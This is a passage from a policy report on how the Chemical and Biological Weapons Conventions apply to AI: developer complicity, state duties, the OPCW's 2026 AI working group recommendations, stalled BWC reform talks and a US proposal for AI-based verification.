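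Whether an AI company "assists" a weapons effort when its chatbot answers a dangerous question probably depends on what the company knew. The CWC does not specify the state of mind that "assist" requires, so the answer comes largely from national criminal law, which usually punishes a helper who intended the crime or knew about it. If one user among millions gets useful advice on making a poison, and the company knew nothing of the person or the plan, its position is closer to that of a textbook publisher than an accomplice. The case for assistance would be far stronger if its staff had read the conversation, realised that the user was building a weapon and left the account open.

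Some cases fall in between. For example, a company might rate its model "High" in biology, OpenAI's level for models that could give novices real help, and then remove the model's safeguards to attract customers. The company would know about the general danger but not about any particular crime. That is often too little for complicity, though some countries also punish recklessness. No court seems to have decided a case like this.

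The knowledge requirement is especially ill-suited to open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights and run the model privately, so the developer never sees what users ask and is unlikely to know about any one user's crime. The developer also cannot stop the model from helping once the weights are released.

### When a government is answerable for a developer

The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, the conduct of a private person or company counts as the state's own only in limited circumstances, for example when they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a defence ministry hires an AI company to design a chemical weapon, the state is responsible for that work. A state would not normally become responsible for a company's conduct merely by licensing the company or giving it a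 grant.

A government can also break the treaties by failing to act. Article IV of the BWC requires members to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on their territory and anywhere else under their jurisdiction or control. The article does not mention criminal law, but later Review Conferences called for criminal legislation. The CWC explicitly requires members to pass criminal laws and to extend them to citizens who act abroad. The duty to extend them covers only natural persons, so a country need not apply its laws to what its companies do overseas. This limit is significant for AI because the developer, the servers and the user may be in three different countries.

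In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled on how much a state must do to meet a similar duty, the duty to prevent genocide. It held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it from the moment it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. A state does not break the duty just because its efforts fail. The same standard could plausibly apply to the weapons treaties, but this has not been tested. If it does apply, what a government knows about AI helps determine what the treaties require of it. A government that has read developers' warnings about their models would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

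Neither treaty defines what "necessary measures" means for software. It could mean testing models, licensing developers or simply prosecuting people who misuse them, and governments can defend very different choices. A few have begun to write laws for AI developers, but it is hard to argue that the treaties oblige the rest to do the same. Under both treaties, members must also avoid hampering peaceful science. Alexanian and colleagues conclude that controls should make a reasonable distinction between peaceful and prohibited uses. A blanket ban on biological design tools would probably not make that distinction.

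### Defensive research

The CWC permits work "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals", so a government laboratory may use the same models to predict which unknown molecules could be dangerous and then design detectors or antidotes for them. It may also make small amounts of these molecules for testing. Schedule 1 chemicals are subject to fixed limits, including a ceiling of one tonne on the total a country holds for permitted purposes. For unlisted molecules, the treaty requires only that the types and quantities fit the purpose.

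The BWC also permits protective work with agents, but this exception appears only in the part of Article I that covers agents and toxins. The part that covers weapons and delivery systems forbids anything designed to use agents "for hostile purposes" and has no separate exception for defence. In 2001 American journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agent, to understand the threat. Critics thought this broke the treaty, while US officials called it defensive.

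The same argument can arise over AI work that never leaves a computer. If a defence laboratory asks a model for viruses that would defeat existing vaccines, it may be preparing better vaccines or choosing a weapon, and the files could look identical. Urbina's team stayed within the treaties because it was investigating misuse and made none of the molecules. A state running a secret military project with the same output would find it harder to persuade its neighbours that its purpose was permitted, and neither treaty obliges it to show them the files.

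### Better national laws or new international rules?

The definitions in the existing treaties support the view that those treaties suffice. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, call the BWC's purpose-based definition "resilient and future-proof", and it has covered half a century of genetic engineering without an amendment. On this view, the weak point is national law. Alexanian and colleagues found that every country they knew to have DNA synthesis companies controls exports of some genetic material, but few apply similar controls to domestic transfers. The treaty obligations were the same for exports and domestic transfers, so governments can close this gap themselves.

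The CWC can also keep up with new science through its regular reviews and its standing board of 25 scientific advisers (Clapham and Hotchkiss, 2025, *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change*). Negotiating a special ban on AI-designed weapons also carries tactical risks, because it could suggest that the present ban does not cover them and could give governments that dislike other parts of the treaties a chance to reopen those parts.

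Those who want new rules worry mostly about the work that precedes a weapon. Modern Diplomacy notes that people can design molecules on a computer anywhere, without the declarations and inspections that apply to chemical plants, and argues that the CWC should cover the design tools too. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a competition paper, describes an "accountability vacuum" as technology outpaces the BWC's definition of a biological weapon. Kiyaei and Roul's *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (November 2025) asked CWC members to develop norms for the use of AI in chemical industries.

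The claim that something is missing is much stronger than the claim that the definitions are out of date, which is the weakest part of this case. Barry de Vries, a lawyer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), considers the BWC broad enough to cover AI but warns that the lack of verification and the slow pace of talks could leave it ill-equipped. Better national laws would help against private offenders but would do little about a government that was itself breaking the treaty. Even willing governments may disagree about what they owe one another when a model trained in one country helps a criminal in another.

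A formal amendment is unlikely. Under the CWC, a single vote against it at the amendment conference would defeat it. Members are more likely to agree on how to interpret the existing text. The BWC's Review Conferences have already interpreted Article I as banning the use of biological weapons, as Lieber Institute author de Vries notes. In 2021, the CWC's members voted to adopt an understanding that law enforcement does not include spraying certain drugs that act on the brain. They could likewise agree that "develop" includes designing a weapon on a computer, and that "assist" includes knowingly supplying a model for that purpose.

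Any such agreement is up to governments. The specialists who studied AI for the OPCW addressed only the science and left political questions to the Director-General and the members, according to the OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group now discussing how to strengthen the BWC can adopt recommendations only by consensus, and a conference of the treaty's members must then decide whether to act on them.

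## What has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons done about AI?

The OPCW has mostly studied AI, which it has followed for more than a decade. In March 2026, a group of specialists it had appointed published a 120-page report with 16 recommendations. It has also started to use AI in its own work and to hire people who understand it. The OPCW does not regulate AI developers, and the specialists acknowledged that it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

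### From databases to a working group

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board began with the data that chemistry models learn from. In 2012 it told members that databases of chemicals, especially those that affect living things, were growing and were increasingly shared worldwide. The Board discussed uses of AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017, and its 2018 report to members included a section on big data and AI. In June 2022, three months after Urbina's team published its work on toxic molecules, the Board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. By 2023 it wanted the OPCW to look at how AI could help the organisation as well as at the risks.

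The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. In April the Director-General, Fernando Arias, met ten outside experts. IBM, Google DeepMind and the consultancy Accenture took part, according to AiXist (2025), a consortium of non-governmental organisations concerned with AI and existential risk. In July Arias announced he would set up a temporary working group on AI. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a global conference in Rabat on AI and the CWC, with 190 participants from 46 states parties, just under a quarter of its members.

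The 2024 meetings showed that some members have advanced AI and good data systems, while others lack the expertise, the money or any rules for protecting sensitive data. The Rabat conference stressed that all regions should share the benefits of AI, according to an OPCW (2025) note on a later workshop in Shanghai. The OPCW cannot treat AI only as a threat, because many of its members worry about being left behind.

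The OPCW also runs a small grant programme, the AI Research Challenge, with British support. It funds four research teams to find ways to use AI in the organisation's work, and the working group thought the results might help identify chemicals from instrument readings.

### The working group's report

The working group had 15 members from 14 states parties, drawn from the Board, universities, the armed forces, and technology and chemical companies. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a member of the Board, chaired it. Its mandate ran for all of 2025. It met in full three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. The group heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts, and agreed all its recommendations by consensus.

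The group found that AI lets people design toxic chemicals with less expertise. It based this on published research and presentations, and did not run its own trials with users. The finding is a careful expert judgement, but it adds little to the evidence on how much AI would help somebody make a chemical weapon in practice.

Ten of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own tools and staff, or its members' ability to use AI. The other six concern keeping up with AI, working with outsiders and spotting misuse. That balance makes sense because the OPCW controls its own software and training but has no authority over AI companies.

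### Laboratories, vendors and developers

The group wants the OPCW to formally monitor automated laboratories. Investigators have traditionally looked for purchases of chemicals and equipment, but a remote laboratory's customer may buy neither. The group recommends regular contact with leading developers, periodic technical assessments and exercises based on realistic cases. An exercise could test whether a laboratory's staff would notice a suspicious order. The OPCW would learn where the weak points are, but governments and the laboratories' owners would have to fix them.

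Another recommendation is that the Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, should keep an up-to-date list of vendors that offer synthesis-planning tools, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. The list would record what each tool can do, how people access it and which safeguards it has. Staff could then explain the CWC to the vendors and encourage them to check who their users are, block requests for prohibited chemicals and test new models for dangerous abilities before release.

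Vendors could ignore this advice, since the OPCW cannot compel them to follow it. Some of the tools are also open-source, so people can run them on their own computers without any vendor checks. The OPCW could use the list to see which of these tools are available, but it would have little influence over how people use them. The Secretariat would also need to keep parts of the list confidential, because they would help people with harmful aims find capable tools that don't require identity checks.

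The group also proposes partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and scientific journals. In similar earlier work, members of the OPCW's education and outreach board helped develop The Hague Ethical Guidelines, which promote responsible practice in chemistry. Many people who build chemistry software trained as programmers and may know nothing about the CWC. Partnerships are an easy way to prevent careless mistakes, such as publishing a model without considering how somebody might misuse it, but they would not deter anyone who intends harm.

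### Signs of misuse, and who could see them

The most ambitious of these six recommendations is a list of indicators to help member states' authorities recognise misuse of AI. The group suggested four initial indicators and proposed workshops where national experts could develop the list. The table shows what each indicator might reveal, who would probably hold the evidence and why an innocent person might trigger it.

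| Indicator | What it might show | Who would hold the data | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acquires or makes scheduled, toxic or closely related new chemicals without a legitimate reason | A project has moved from the computer to the laboratory | Chemical suppliers, customs and licensing offices, and the laboratory itself | Research that the authorities do not know about, or missing paperwork |
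| Unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis-planning platform | A user keeps looking for ways to make dangerous chemicals | The platform's operator, or only the user if the tool runs on a private computer | Work on antidotes, pesticides or safety |
| Sensitive queries through an anonymised programming interface (a channel through which software sends requests to a model) | A user is hiding who is asking | The platform sees the query, while the intermediary may know the user's identity | A company is hiding its research from competitors |
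| Rapid prototyping of new ingredients or intermediate chemicals | Someone is looking for a route that avoids controlled materials | The design platform, the automated laboratory or the manufacturer | Ordinary drug discovery |

The first indicator would appear whether or not the person had used AI. Existing controls on chemicals are better suited to detecting it than the other three, although it appears late. The others could give earlier warning, but private companies hold most of the evidence.

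The OPCW has no access to those companies' logs. Each CWC member has a national authority that deals with the OPCW and usually handles industry declarations and inspections. It would not normally see the logs either, unless a company reported a user or investigators had a legal power to demand the records. A list of indicators would therefore help mainly in countries where companies are required or willing to look for these signs and know whom to tell.

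False alarms are another difficulty. If a platform had 100,000 users, of whom two were planning a weapon, an indicator that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 1,000 innocent users and at most two guilty ones. Combining indicators would help, because an anonymous user who asks about dangerous molecules and then buys unusual ingredients is much more suspicious than one who does only one or the other. But the platform, the intermediary and the supplier may be three companies in three countries, and none would see the whole pattern.

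### Reading declarations

The OPCW's clearest use for AI is processing the declarations that roughly 90 states parties submit about their chemical facilities and activities. These can be in any of six languages and range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and staff have to type their contents into the system. As a result, the OPCW cannot easily search or compare the declarations it has collected since 1997.

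The group proposes a system that would turn each declaration into machine-readable text, extract the relevant details and store them in a secure database. Staff would check the extracted data against the original before approving it. The system would have to preserve the declaration exactly as the government submitted it, including any mistakes, so that staff could tell whether an error came from the government or from the software. Otherwise, a misread decimal point could look like a treaty violation. The group took these principles from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and has begun using AI to process reports. The group recommends starting with a pilot on a small number of declarations.

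Once the data are searchable, the OPCW could look for anomalies such as transfer discrepancies. For example, one country might declare that it exported 50 tonnes of a scheduled chemical to another, while the second declares that it imported only 30. The cause may be a clerical error or a shipment that crossed the border at the end of the year. But such comparisons are valuable because no government controls both declarations, so an honest trading partner's declaration can reveal what another country left out.

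This would not solve the problem of unlisted chemicals, because a secret programme that used only those chemicals might leave no discrepancy to find. Evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete has come largely from visits, samples, interviews and documents. In January 2026 the new Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). OPCW experts scanned the pages and are analysing them. Software that reads and searches documents could presumably also speed up this kind of work.

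The OPCW keeps its confidential data on computers with no connection to outside networks, so its staff cannot paste declarations into a commercial chatbot. The group recommends a custom chatbot that would run inside this closed system. It could translate and summarise documents and give inspectors quick answers about equipment or chemical processes.

### Identifying chemicals and training inspectors

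To identify an unknown substance, chemists often measure its spectrum, a pattern that depends on the structure of its molecules. A mass spectrometer, for instance, breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. Chemists then compare the spectrum with a library of spectra from known substances. Libraries cover only a fraction of the molecules that exist, so a new chemical weapon might not be in any of them.

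Two kinds of AI model could help the OPCW identify an agent that is not on any Schedule. Some predict a molecule's spectrum from its structure, which allows chemists to build libraries of spectra for molecules that nobody has made. Others propose the structures most likely to have produced a measured spectrum. A match with a predicted spectrum is weaker evidence than a match with one measured from a real sample. If the finding would lead to an accusation against a government, a laboratory would probably need to make a small reference sample and confirm the match.

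The group also recommends evaluating software that combines readings from several kinds of sensor. Sensors that measure different properties of a substance seldom make the same mistake. If two detectors each gave a false alarm once in 100 tests, and their errors were independent, both would do so in about one test in 10,000. But a system that sounds the alarm only when both detectors agree will also miss more real agents. General-purpose AI models perform poorly on chemical data because of its noise and overlapping signals, so the OPCW would need purpose-built models, and its partner laboratories would have to test the developers' claims.

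The group favours training with simulated chemical plants and virtual reality exercises in which AI introduces unexpected events and an instructor can step in. Inspectors could use these to practise for situations too dangerous or rare to stage in real life. The OPCW already uses some virtual reality in training.

All this could help inspectors prepare better and save them desk time, but they still have to travel. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. It planned 210 for 2026, but Arias warned the Executive Council in March that it might not complete them all because of insecurity, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

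### Mapping possible weapons

The group's most sensitive proposal is that the OPCW should explore using AI to map chemicals related to known chemical warfare agents. Thousands of these chemicals may be about as deadly as the known agents but fall outside current controls. AI tools could predict which of them are toxic and stable, how easily they evaporate and how detectors would register them. The group also suggests using synthesis-planning tools to find new routes to known agents, especially routes that start from uncontrolled chemicals.

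Defence would benefit because the OPCW could prepare detectors and reference data before an attack, rather than afterwards as happened in Salisbury, and could tell members which unlisted ingredients deserve attention. The group cites already published studies of this kind, including some led by one of its members, that predict the properties of possible nerve agents to prepare for ones that nobody has yet identified.

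But a complete map would also be a list of candidate weapons, with ways to make them from uncontrolled materials. It would be more dangerous than the list Urbina's team generated, because experts would have checked it and added synthesis routes.

Secrecy would be hard to maintain. Arias told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the OPCW had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the Council's previous session in October, along with an advanced malware campaign. In 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack into the organisation's wireless network. A closed computer system would help against outsiders, but OPCW professional staff may serve for no more than seven years, so people who had worked on the map would regularly leave. The organisation also answers to its member governments, some of which accuse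 others of using chemical weapons, and it would have to decide which of them could see the results.

The predictions also have limits. The group cites a 2018 study in which a model achieved 87% balanced accuracy across nine kinds of toxicity test, compared with 81% for repeated animal tests. But as with the predictions of Urbina's team, this gives less assurance about molecules unlike those already tested. Part of a secret map could be wrong, and few outsiders would be able to correct it.

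Separating the parts of the proposal would be safer. Predicted spectra help a detector recognise a molecule but are of fairly little use to an attacker trying to make it. Toxicity rankings are more sensitive, and synthesis routes are the most sensitive. The OPCW could begin with spectra and commission work on routes only where it had a specific question, such as whether members should watch a particular ingredient.

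### What followed

The report is not legally binding. The Scientific Advisory Board and its working groups advise the Director-General, and neither he nor member governments have to accept their recommendations. Almost all the recommendations are for the OPCW. Only one, on partnerships between members with advanced AI and those with less, gives member governments a direct role, and it is voluntary.

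The working group's report is dated 3 March 2026, and the OPCW announced it on 11 March, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. Arias told the Executive Council on 10 March that members could already read it, but that the Board had to adopt it formally before he could endorse it. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) lists the Board's next session for 5 to 8 May. The Director-General customarily comments on the Board's reports in a note to the Council. His note on the previous session, the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), came about two months after that session.

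Germany welcomed the recommendations at the Council meeting. Its deputy representative said that AI could find patterns in the OPCW's data that people might miss, and that Germany looked forward to "concrete steps" by the Secretariat (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). He also welcomed a new post for an AI adviser.

This seems to be the post advertised in the OPCW's *Senior Science Policy Officer (AI, Data Sciences and Knowledge Management) (P-4)*, which closed on 4 March 2026, a day after the date on the report. The officer would follow developments in AI, advise the rest of the organisation, raise money for projects and run its knowledge management, on a two-year contract. That is a useful start, but the group had in mind several data scientists and engineers. The officer would report to the Science Policy Adviser, a post the OPCW was also trying to fill. Applications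 for that post were open until 28 September, according to *OPCW*, a vacancy notice from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs.

Some of the OPCW's other work on AI began before the report came out. In 2025 it introduced an AI-supported platform that scans scientific papers, patents and news for relevant technology. That November, more than 200 delegates from 141 member states attended its annual meeting of national authorities, where AI was among the priorities.

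How much more the OPCW does about AI may depend on funding. The Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, considered the OPCW (2025) budget for 2026 and 2027 in November 2025, before the group had finished its report. The larger projects, such as the declarations system, may therefore depend on savings elsewhere, voluntary contributions or a later budget. The OPCW is already short of cash at times, and in 2025 late payments by members forced it to take €3 million from its reserve. Arias has since left office, and his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, must decide which recommendations to pursue and persuade the members to pay for them.

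## How are the members of the Biological Weapons Convention dealing with AI?

BWC members have not agreed on anything specific to AI. Since 2023 they have been negotiating a package of reforms to the treaty, which includes a scientific advisory body that could study AI for them. By late August 2026 they had provisionally agreed on more than 90% of the text. The remaining text was the most contested, and any one country could block the whole package.

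The OPCW was able to set up its working group on AI within months because it already had a Director-General and a board of scientists. The BWC has neither, so its members first have to create an advisory body, which means agreeing on who chooses the experts, who pays them and who receives their reports.

### Why the BWC has no inspectors or scientific board

The governments that negotiated the BWC around 1970 left inspections out. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors on its territory, and many Western officials thought that biological weapons had little military use and that inspectors could not reliably find them. Biology does make checking harder. Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare the quantities going in and coming out, but this doesn't work for living organisms because they multiply and die, as Richard Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working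 Group* (2025).

In the 1990s, members tried to give the treaty a way to check compliance. In September 1993 a group of government experts reported on 21 possible measures and concluded that some would strengthen the treaty. Negotiations on a binding protocol followed. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that its inspections would not catch a determined cheat and could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Other governments also disagreed on fundamental points, according to Frederico Meyer, who chairs the current talks and was a Brazilian diplomat in Geneva at the time. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the American refusal was enough to end the negotiations.

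According to CBW Events, nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of BWC verification since the 1993 report. That report came out two years before scientists published the first complete genome of a free-living organism.

The treaty requires its Review Conferences to take new science into account, but they meet only about every five years and have much else to do. Many members now accept that reviewing science this way is too slow.

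### A working group with seven topics

The Ninth Review Conference, in 2022, set up a working group open to all members and gave it 60 working days, spread over 2023 to 2026. It has seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for countries that suffer an attack
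- the treaty's organisation and finances

The group works by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a proposal. The Review Conference, which must approve the group's recommendations, works the same way in practice.

The 2022 conference also asked the group to design two new bodies, called mechanisms. One would advise members on science. The other would pay for laboratories, training and similar help in poorer countries, because Article X of the BWC promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Neither body is likely to be approved without the other, so the prospects for international advice on AI depend partly on disputes over who may sit on the aid fund's committee.

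### The proposed advisory body

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which Meyer circulated in October 2025, sets out the scientific mechanism in detail. Delegates have since changed parts of it but kept its basic design, which combines a large group open to every country with a smaller one that can do detailed work.

| Body | Members | Meetings | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
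| Review Group | One expert from each member state that nominates one | Four days a year | A broad review of the year's topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts, who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments | Two meetings a year, three days each | Findings and recommendations on the same topics |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts each, including outsiders from member states | As needed | Advice on one narrow question by a set date |

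The Review Conference would choose broad themes, and member states or the experts could propose specific topics within them. In August 2026 delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to the members every year and that each Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. The mechanism would only give advice. The October 2025 draft would add three full-time staff to an office of four to support the mechanism.

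A temporary working group would be the natural way to study AI, as it was for the OPCW. Under the October draft, the Reporting Committee would recommend such a group and the mechanism's chair would propose it to the convention's members. It would go ahead if there was enough money and no government objected in writing, so a single government could block a study of AI. In February 2026 some delegations wanted only a Review Conference to be able to create these groups, while others warned that experts might then wait years to examine something urgent. Delegates agreed that a group would normally need 60 days' notice before meeting, but that the group's members could shorten this, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of the August session they had also agreed on a paragraph about creating the groups.

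In 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, brought experts to Trieste, Italy, for a trial run of an advisory body for the BWC, with AI as the test topic.

The draft suggests that the experts' report on AI would have to cover risks, benefits, and new ways of governing the technology. On risks, the experts might assess whether the 2025 trial with novices is still useful to governments now that the models have improved. AI-designed phages would belong under both risks and benefits. The experts could also recommend that members pay for a new laboratory trial, or suggest what national laws on biological design tools should cover. RAND is developing a graded risk scale for such tools, which the experts could use as a starting point.

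The experts would probably disagree about tacit knowledge, as specialists do now. The draft requires them to adopt their reports by consensus but also to include minority views. They could do both by agreeing that a report describes their disagreement fairly. At a discussion held by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in August 2026, people with experience of similar bodies said that recording dissent openly can be more useful than playing it down (UNIDIR, 2026). They also warned that scientific advice has an impact only when somebody translates it for diplomats.

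The October draft would not give the experts the right to test AI models or see developers' records. They would have to rely on published research and whatever governments and companies chose to share. But many governments have no institute that can assess an AI model, and a report by experts from all regions might persuade them more than a warning from the US or British government or a company.

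If the Review Conference creates the mechanism in 2027, its first regular report will probably reach members in 2028. Even the OPCW, which already had an institution to support the work, took about 20 months from announcing its AI group to publishing the group's report.

### From half the text to 93.5%

Many members wanted to create the two mechanisms early, at a special conference in 2025. Russia halted that plan in December 2024 with an interpretation of the working group's mandate that the vast majority of members did not share.

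When delegates discussed a new draft in August 2025, some objected to naming particular technologies because the text would soon look dated. The science section of the October version therefore refers to "emerging and converging technologies" and does not mention AI. It encourages members to voluntarily look ahead for technologies that people could misuse and share what they learn. The broad wording is sensible in a text meant to last, but it means that nobody has to study AI unless members choose it as a topic.

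The 2022 conference urged the group to finish by the end of 2025. That December, delegates went through a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph and had reached page 21 when time ran out. They had agreed on about half of the text. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation, and Guthrie could not tell whether it was trying to improve the report or use up the time. Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN had warned that missing the deadline would probably delay any reforms until at least 2028.

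The members' annual meeting the following week opened and closed on the same day. Russia objected to the arrangements for observers, as it had in the two previous years, so the meeting could do little more than set dates.

At an extra session in February 2026, the agreed share of the text rose from about 60% to 75%. Meyer marked formally agreed text in green and informally agreed text in yellow. He held further consultations roughly once a month, and hoped to get the yellow text formally agreed quickly at the start of the August session. But one delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph. Others then withheld agreement on text they had accepted in the informal talks, and Meyer asked them why they had sent diplomats to those talks.

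The week went better after that, and Meyer told the closing meeting that 93.5% of the text was green or yellow, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software. Another 4.7% was disputed wording in square brackets. These percentages measure the amount of text and are a poor guide to how hard the rest will be to settle, since a dispute over two bracketed words, "by consensus", can hold up a whole mechanism. Even the green text is provisional, because no member has to stand by any of it unless all of them accept the complete report.

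### The remaining disputes

Delegates disagree over whether the new bodies should make every decision by consensus. Supporters say cooperation between states depends on it, since no country should be bound by a decision it opposed. Critics reply that a few governments now use consensus as a veto. The historical record doesn't clearly support either side. Consensus protects small countries as well as large ones, but it also allowed the United States to end the protocol talks in 2001.

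A related dispute, probably the most important one for AI, is over the role of the annual meeting. Some members want it to make decisions about the new bodies between Review Conferences, while others would leave those decisions to the Review Conference. Under the second approach, if the Review Conference failed to agree on a topic or a list of experts, the advisory body might have to wait five years for another chance. There is a precedent for more flexibility, since the 2017 annual meeting adopted a programme of work after the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on one.

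Guthrie thinks trade restrictions are probably the hardest subject. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences, but exporting countries regard these refusals as sovereign decisions. In August, India and Norway led small-group talks on the issue, and delegates agreed one paragraph by reusing language from earlier conferences.

The BWC's budget is roughly $2 million a year, and the first round of reforms would cost two to three times that, both small sums by government standards. In August, members argued mostly about the aid fund, especially whether it could accept money from donors that are not BWC members. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

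### Iran, Russia and the United States

Iran's main argument is that all seven topics deserve equal treatment, and it has long pressed for more on peaceful cooperation. Under the draft discussed at the closing meeting in August, the aid mechanism "should" report on its work. The United States wanted to weaken this to "may", and Iran wanted to strengthen it to "will".

In December 2025 Iran also argued that new biology with a significant chemical side belongs under the CWC, not the BWC. CBW Events points out that if CWC members reasoned the same way, work that combined the two sciences would fall outside both treaties. AI-designed toxins are one example. Both treaties ban toxin weapons today, and weakening that overlap would be a mistake.

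Russia presents its objections as a defence of consensus and of clear legal obligations. It wants the text to separate what members must do from what is voluntary, and it wants members to declare their military laboratories abroad. It opposes giving observers a larger role. When delegates discussed which UN office should host the aid fund, Russia argued that the arrangement would have to change once the BWC had its own organisation. Others replied that such an organisation was at least a decade away. According to Guthrie, Iran objects to the substance, while Russia has seemed to use procedure to prevent discussion of it.

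The United States raised questions in August about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. It wants future verification talks to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy them, while many others want the talks to cover more of the treaty. President Trump proposed an AI system for checking compliance in September 2025, so the United States is not against such checks in principle. According to CBW Events, the United States also objected to outside donors for the aid fund without making its reasons clear. It was the only delegation that did not accept compromise wording on a fair balance of regions and sexes among the scientific experts. Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if experts discussed such matters without people from countries like his, which has many disease outbreaks.

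### The Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists are ten voluntary principles on subjects such as ethics, training and the careful publication of results. Scientists at Tianjin University in China and Johns Hopkins University in the United States wrote them with the InterAcademy Partnership in 2021. They place very few demands on governments. A university or company could use them to write a code for people who build biological design tools.

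In 2022 the United States wanted the Review Conference to endorse the guidelines, which are voluntary and were written jointly by Chinese and American scientists. By December 2025 it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed only these guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence about them. By then the draft wording had already been weakened from "endorse" to "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note", but China said it would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". If members cannot agree on how strongly to support voluntary guidelines, they are unlikely to agree soon on anything stricter for AI.

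### December 2026 and the next Review Conference

The working group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting from 14 to 16 December. In early December the outcome was still undecided. If the group adopts its report, the annual meeting will set dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. That conference can then create the two mechanisms and a further group on verification. Meyer wants some decisions to take effect at that conference, because a slower process might not produce anything until the next review conference, in 2032.

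There is reason to expect a deal, because most delegations support the package and negotiators often save their final concessions for the last days. But the group has only five working days left, and small delegations cannot follow several meetings at once. The disputes over consensus and the annual meeting are also about political choices, which better drafting will not resolve.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He meant that members would lose even the progress they made in 2022. The ban itself would remain in force, but members would need a new decision to keep meeting every year. The 2022 decision provided for annual meetings only until 2026, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Without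 a new decision, members might not formally consider AI again after 2027 until as late as 2032.

CBW Events reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice. Its parties could discuss how to investigate alleged attacks and what scientific advice investigators need. They also wouldn't have to balance a scientific body against an aid fund, because the Protocol has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X.

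The move would help less with AI than it seems to. The Protocol bans only the use of these weapons, and advice on investigating an attack would come too late to prevent one. Iran, Russia and the United States are also parties to the Protocol, so the move would break the deadlock only if the other members were willing to go ahead without them.

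## Could AI be used to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention?

AI could help governments decide where to look for violations, but it could not establish that a country had broken the treaty. Software can process far more reports, research papers and satellite images than the treaty's four-person office can. But most suspicious patterns in biology have innocent explanations, and member countries have no right to inspect one another's laboratories to check. The United States proposed an AI system for checking compliance in September 2025 but does not appear to have published a design since.

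### The American proposal

President Donald Trump promised in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 to lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, because the United States had rejected the draft protocol on inspections in 2001 and had been wary of the subject since. Trump discussed biological weapons for less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech, and his government released no document explaining the plan. These details come from The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account by a blogger who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years.

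In October, American diplomats took the idea to the First Committee, where UN members discuss disarmament. In its opening statement, the United States said that Trump had encouraged countries to join a "U.S.-led AI verification initiative", but it named none that had joined. On 22 October, the United States (2025) made a looser promise of "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. This wording would also cover software that helps a government fill in its own forms, which would count as implementation but would not check whether anyone was cheating. On 27 October, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements generally.

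Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave more detail on 15 December 2025 at a lunchtime event during the BWC's annual meeting in Geneva. He said AI could help governments prepare their yearly BWC reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen DNA orders, and that it might "possibly support eventual verification measures". When he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. The event's flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as one of three questions. According to The Trench, officials from three other departments spoke after DiNanno, gave mostly introductory talks and sidestepped questions about how to make sure that AI verification worked.

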